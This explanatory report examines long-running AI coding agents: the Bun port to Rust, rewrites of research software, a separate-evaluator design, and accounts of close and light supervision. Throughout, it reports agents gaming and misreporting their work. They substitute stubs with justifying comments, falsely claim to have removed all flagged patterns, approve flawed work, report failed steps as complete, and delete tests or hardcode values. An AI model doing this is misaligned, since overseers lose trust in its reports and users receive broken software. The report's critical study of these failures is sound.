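The most impressive documented success is the port of Bun to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its developers originally wrote it mainly in Zig, where programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory causes a leak, and using memory after releasing it can crash the program. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many attempts to use memory after its release.

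Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. The agents ran in Claude Code with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the work had five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the answers into a guide, `PORTING.md`. Agents then traced how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file.
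2. As a trial, agents translated three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in separate context windows, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. Up to 64 agents repeated this for all 1,448 files. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which ran yet.
4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They got Bun's commands to start and then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms.

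Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, agents in the same folder undid each other's changes with `git` commands, so he banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, the agents substituted stubs for functions that wouldn't compile and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours. Two agents were already reviewing every change, but evidently a person had to notice the pattern.

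At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. That is plausible, since a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 or more because developers keep adding features to the old program, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* But the estimate is untested, because nobody attempted the port without agents. The 11 days also exclude the time between the merge and the first release in Rust, Bun 1.4, which came more than three months later, on 20 August.

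### What the old program supplied

The agents had very little to design because Sumner told them to keep Bun's architecture and to write Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig. A reviewing agent could therefore compare each new file with the old one. Whenever the guide didn't specify what a function should do, the agents could check the Zig version.

Bun also had an unusually good test suite for this purpose. Its tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behaviour, so they didn't depend on whether Bun was written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he verified himself that the tests were running.

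The shop's team would have the same advantages if it translated a working refund service into another programming language. It could send the same thousand cancelled orders to both versions and compare the amounts. When an agent adds refunds for the first time, there is no earlier version to compare against. Someone has to decide whether a refund includes shipping, and an agent that decides wrongly may write tests that expect the wrong amount. Mann's signing program was also a new design, and its tests passed although its core was missing.

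Completeness is also easier to check in a port, because each of the 1,448 Zig files needs a Rust counterpart. A new design can only be checked against its written requirements, which may be incomplete.

### Defects in the port

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. The developers had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

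```
// Zig: assert is a function, so insertStale always runs
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: release builds drop the whole line, including the call
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In debug builds, both versions added the file to the list that the development server uses to reload changed pages. But in release builds, the Rust version didn't add it, and reloading broke in some projects that used React.

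Another regression came from a leftover placeholder. Bun keeps file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64, with a comment that called the number a "stand-in" until a later phase. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit. More than a million checks had missed the error. A text search for words like "TODO" and "placeholder" could easily have missed it too, because the agent had used a different word.

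More defects appeared after the release. The release notes *Bun v1.4.1* (4 September 2026) list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less timed out too early.

The port can't have caused all 15 regressions. According to Bun's own notes, version 1.4 also passed 1,517 more tests from the Node.js project and added features such as image processing and scheduled jobs. One of the regressions concerned arrays that contain themselves, which the JavaScript engine normally handles, and Bun's engine is an existing C++ library that the agents didn't translate. Ordinary development also produces regressions; for example, Bun 1.4.2 fixed one that 1.4.1 had introduced. On the other hand, some of the remaining issues may come from the port even though they don't have the label.

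Two outside checks support Sumner's account. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had reported a memory leak. A test script used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds on the last Zig version, but never more than about 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program that Anthropic distributes, so the port was in wide use by July. Neither check shows whether Bun has fewer bugs overall than it would have in Zig.

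### When agreement with the old program is not enough

Scientific software is a harder test because a result can look reasonable and still be wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and academic partners published a field report on eight projects, mostly in biology, in which researchers used agents such as Codex and Claude Code. According to The Decoder's summary, *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the agents finished well-defined work quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether it was scientifically correct.

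In one project, agents rewrote STAR, a program with more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, in Rust. STAR finds where short pieces of genetic sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. In a test on yeast, the two versions gave the same result for 99.815% of single reads and disagreed on about one in 540. Judging whether that difference matters requires knowing how researchers use the output.

The project bayesm, a statistics package, shows that an original program doesn't catch every mistake. Its Rust version ran two to 20 times faster, but the first versions of two advanced methods contained errors. In one method, the agent had inverted a setting, so that a value of 4 acted like 0.25. The same method had a second bug, which tests of agreement had missed. Researchers found it with *simulation-based calibration*:

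1. Pick a true value at random and generate artificial data from it.
2. Run the program on the data. It returns a range of plausible values.
3. Count how many of these lie below the true value.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. If the program is correct, every count should come up about equally often.

The counts were clearly skewed with the bug and roughly even after the fix. This test doesn't need an original program, but someone has to know that the test exists and that the method requires it.

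Philip Ewels, who led the RustQC project, built a separate test harness and never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work. RustQC combines 15 quality-control tools and cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. But speed alone is weak evidence for a rewrite. The author of FastQC, one of the tools, kept the original Java program. When the team applied its improvements to that program, it became three times faster, as the Rust version had.

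### A separate evaluator for new applications

A new application has no original to compare with, so its developers have to find another check. An engineer at Anthropic noticed that agents praised their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, and therefore gave the checking to a different agent. The system had three:

- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It left out technical details, because a mistake there would have spread to everything built on it.
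- The generator built one feature at a time.
- The evaluator used the running program in a browser, as a customer would, and also tested its server and database. If any of its grades fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again.

Before work began on each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed on a written list of criteria for counting it as done. The list for a game's level editor had 27 criteria.

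The engineer asked this system and a single agent for a tool to make retro video games, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters didn't react to the keyboard because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. The three-agent system produced a playable game, though the engineer got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

The three-agent run cost over 20 times as much. For the same money, the single agent could have made 20 attempts, and the engineer could have kept the best one. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features in ten stages, so the evaluator wasn't the only difference between the two runs. The three-agent system produced a better game in this one comparison, but we can't tell how much the separate evaluator contributed.

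The evaluator was also unreliable at first. Early versions found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its verdicts seemed reasonable.

When Opus 4.6 became available, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and ran the evaluator only after the generator had finished building. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator first found that users couldn't move clips on the timeline, and in its second round that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task goes beyond what the model does reliably alone. The placeholder behind the record button suggests that some features were still beyond what the newer model could do reliably alone.

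### Two weeks of close supervision

In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher at New York University describes working with agents for at least 15 hours a day on a Python program that analyses code in a special-purpose language. The researcher mainly used Claude Code with Opus 4.5.

The researcher wrote a `CLAUDE.md` for each module, including a list of things not to do, and found that the agent often didn't read it or soon stopped following it. Whether these files load depends on which folders they are in, and the diary doesn't record that, so some may never have loaded. Reminding the agent in the chat helped, whatever the cause.

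The agent also tended to make small patches rather than change the design. It used text patterns to tell variables from theorem names, and added rules such as treating every word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When the researcher told it to remove all such patterns, it left some in place but reported that it had removed them all. At other times it identified the root cause of a bug, said that fixing it would be a lot of work and proposed a simpler patch. It could implement a better design quickly once the researcher had described one.

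The researcher estimates in the diary that the project would have taken about a month without agents. It took two weeks at 15 hours a day, or 210 hours, which is more than five ordinary working weeks. If the researcher meant a month of normal working days, the agents saved calendar time but no working hours. If the month also had 15-hour days, the agents roughly halved the hours. The researcher doesn't specify which kind of month, and people often misjudge how long work would have taken without agents.

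### Months of light supervision

HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for working with coding agents, let its own agents build software with little supervision for three or four months. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (2026), based on an interview with company founder Dex Horthy, reports that the code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines and that HumanLayer archived all of it. The code included a very complicated state machine and four processes that communicated through sockets, standard input and output, and an odd event bus.

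Horthy attributes this to agents imitating the code they find, so that they repeat an earlier bad decision. The shop's direct call between services fits that explanation, because a later session could copy it. But Mohammadi and colleagues found that when no document required the better practice in existing code, agents followed it only a third of the time, so imitation probably isn't the whole explanation.

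The interview is weak evidence on its own. It promotes a conference talk, and Horthy sells a product for teams that want to keep control of their code. The interview also doesn't name the models the agents used or count defects. Because the team chose not to repair bad code, the experiment can't show what an hour of review a week would have changed. Still, the interview is the only one of these accounts that describes agents working for months without close supervision.

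Horthy has also tested newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints in total. Fable and Sol each passed ten of the checkpoints, and two runs of Kimi K3 passed eight and seven. He considers the sample too small to be conclusive, but all the models accumulated defects as the programs grew.

### Whether unattended runs fail unnoticed

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues that in most reports of agents building complex software alone for hours or days, the agent failed and nobody noticed. The agent may have deleted a failing test or hardcoded an expected value, then declared success and kept building on the error. *Multi-step SWE* supports the claim that agents often declare success after failing, since its agents reported about half of their failed steps as complete.

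His main evidence is *mutation testing*, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether any test fails. In the shop, a mutation might change the approval rule from "above 500 euros" to "500 euros or more". If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that mistake, but the original program may still be correct.

Gorman's best-known examples are a C compiler from an experiment by the Claude Code team at Anthropic and a web browser from one by Cursor. He says that neither worked, but he gives no test results for either. A compiler or browser usually works on some inputs and fails on others. An outsider could compile a fixed set of programs with both the new compiler and an established one, run them and count the differences in the results, and could test the browser in a similar way on a fixed set of web pages. Without such figures, it is hard to judge Gorman's claim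 or any claim by the companies that the products work.

The projects with independent checks partly answer Gorman. Bun's test suite existed before the port, and Ewels built RustQC's test harness so that no model had to judge its own work. An agent can still falsely claim success, but the next test run will expose the false claim if the tests cover the fault. The tests didn't cover the fault in bayesm or the placeholder in Bun.

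Bun isn't a counterexample to Gorman's central claim, however, that nobody has shown *reliable* work by agents left alone for long periods, because Sumner watched his agents and stopped them from filling the code with stubs. Gorman also sees growing reason to believe that no similar technology will ever do this, but missing evidence up to October 2026 can't establish that. An attempt to port the immunology program MHCflurry failed in early 2025 and a later one succeeded, which one of the program's developers credits to newer models.

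### How the projects compare

| Project | Duration | People's part | Checked against | Problems found | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, 535,496 lines | 11 days to the merge | One engineer monitored the agents | Old program and its tests | 19 regressions by July; at least 15 in version 1.4.0, not all from the port | Bun's creator, employed by the model's maker |
| Anthropic's music program | About 4 hours | One request, after long work on the harness | Specification and evaluator, both from agents | Recording still a placeholder in the second review | Anthropic engineer |
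| Eight research programs | – | Researchers set goals and tests | Mostly older programs, plus statistical tests | Hidden errors in bayesm | OpenAI and the participants |
| New York University project | 2 weeks | At least 15 hours a day | The researcher's own inspection | Duplicated code, patches fitted to single examples | The researcher |
| HumanLayer, 30,000–40,000 lines | 3–4 months | Light supervision | – | Team archived all the code | Founder, in a promotional interview |

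Of the projects with a known duration, only the last two lasted two weeks or more, though Bun came close. The last two had opposite levels of supervision, but they differed in so many other ways that we can learn little about the effect of supervision by comparing them.

Nobody knows how many similar projects failed and were never reported. If 100 teams try a port and only the five that succeed write about it, readers can't tell that the other 95 failed. The field report on research software looks back at completed projects and isn't presented as representative. The failed MHCflurry port is known partly because a later attempt worked. Reports of failure can also be selective. HumanLayer's supports the argument the company uses to sell its product.

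It is also hard to reconstruct how much a person helped the agent. Gorman mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Similarly, a developer who types "are you sure the refunds are connected?" gives the agent a hint that can decide the outcome, and may forget it when writing the report. Sumner describes several of his interventions but doesn't say how many he made. Complete session logs would let an outsider count how often a person, rather than a test or another agent, found the problem first.
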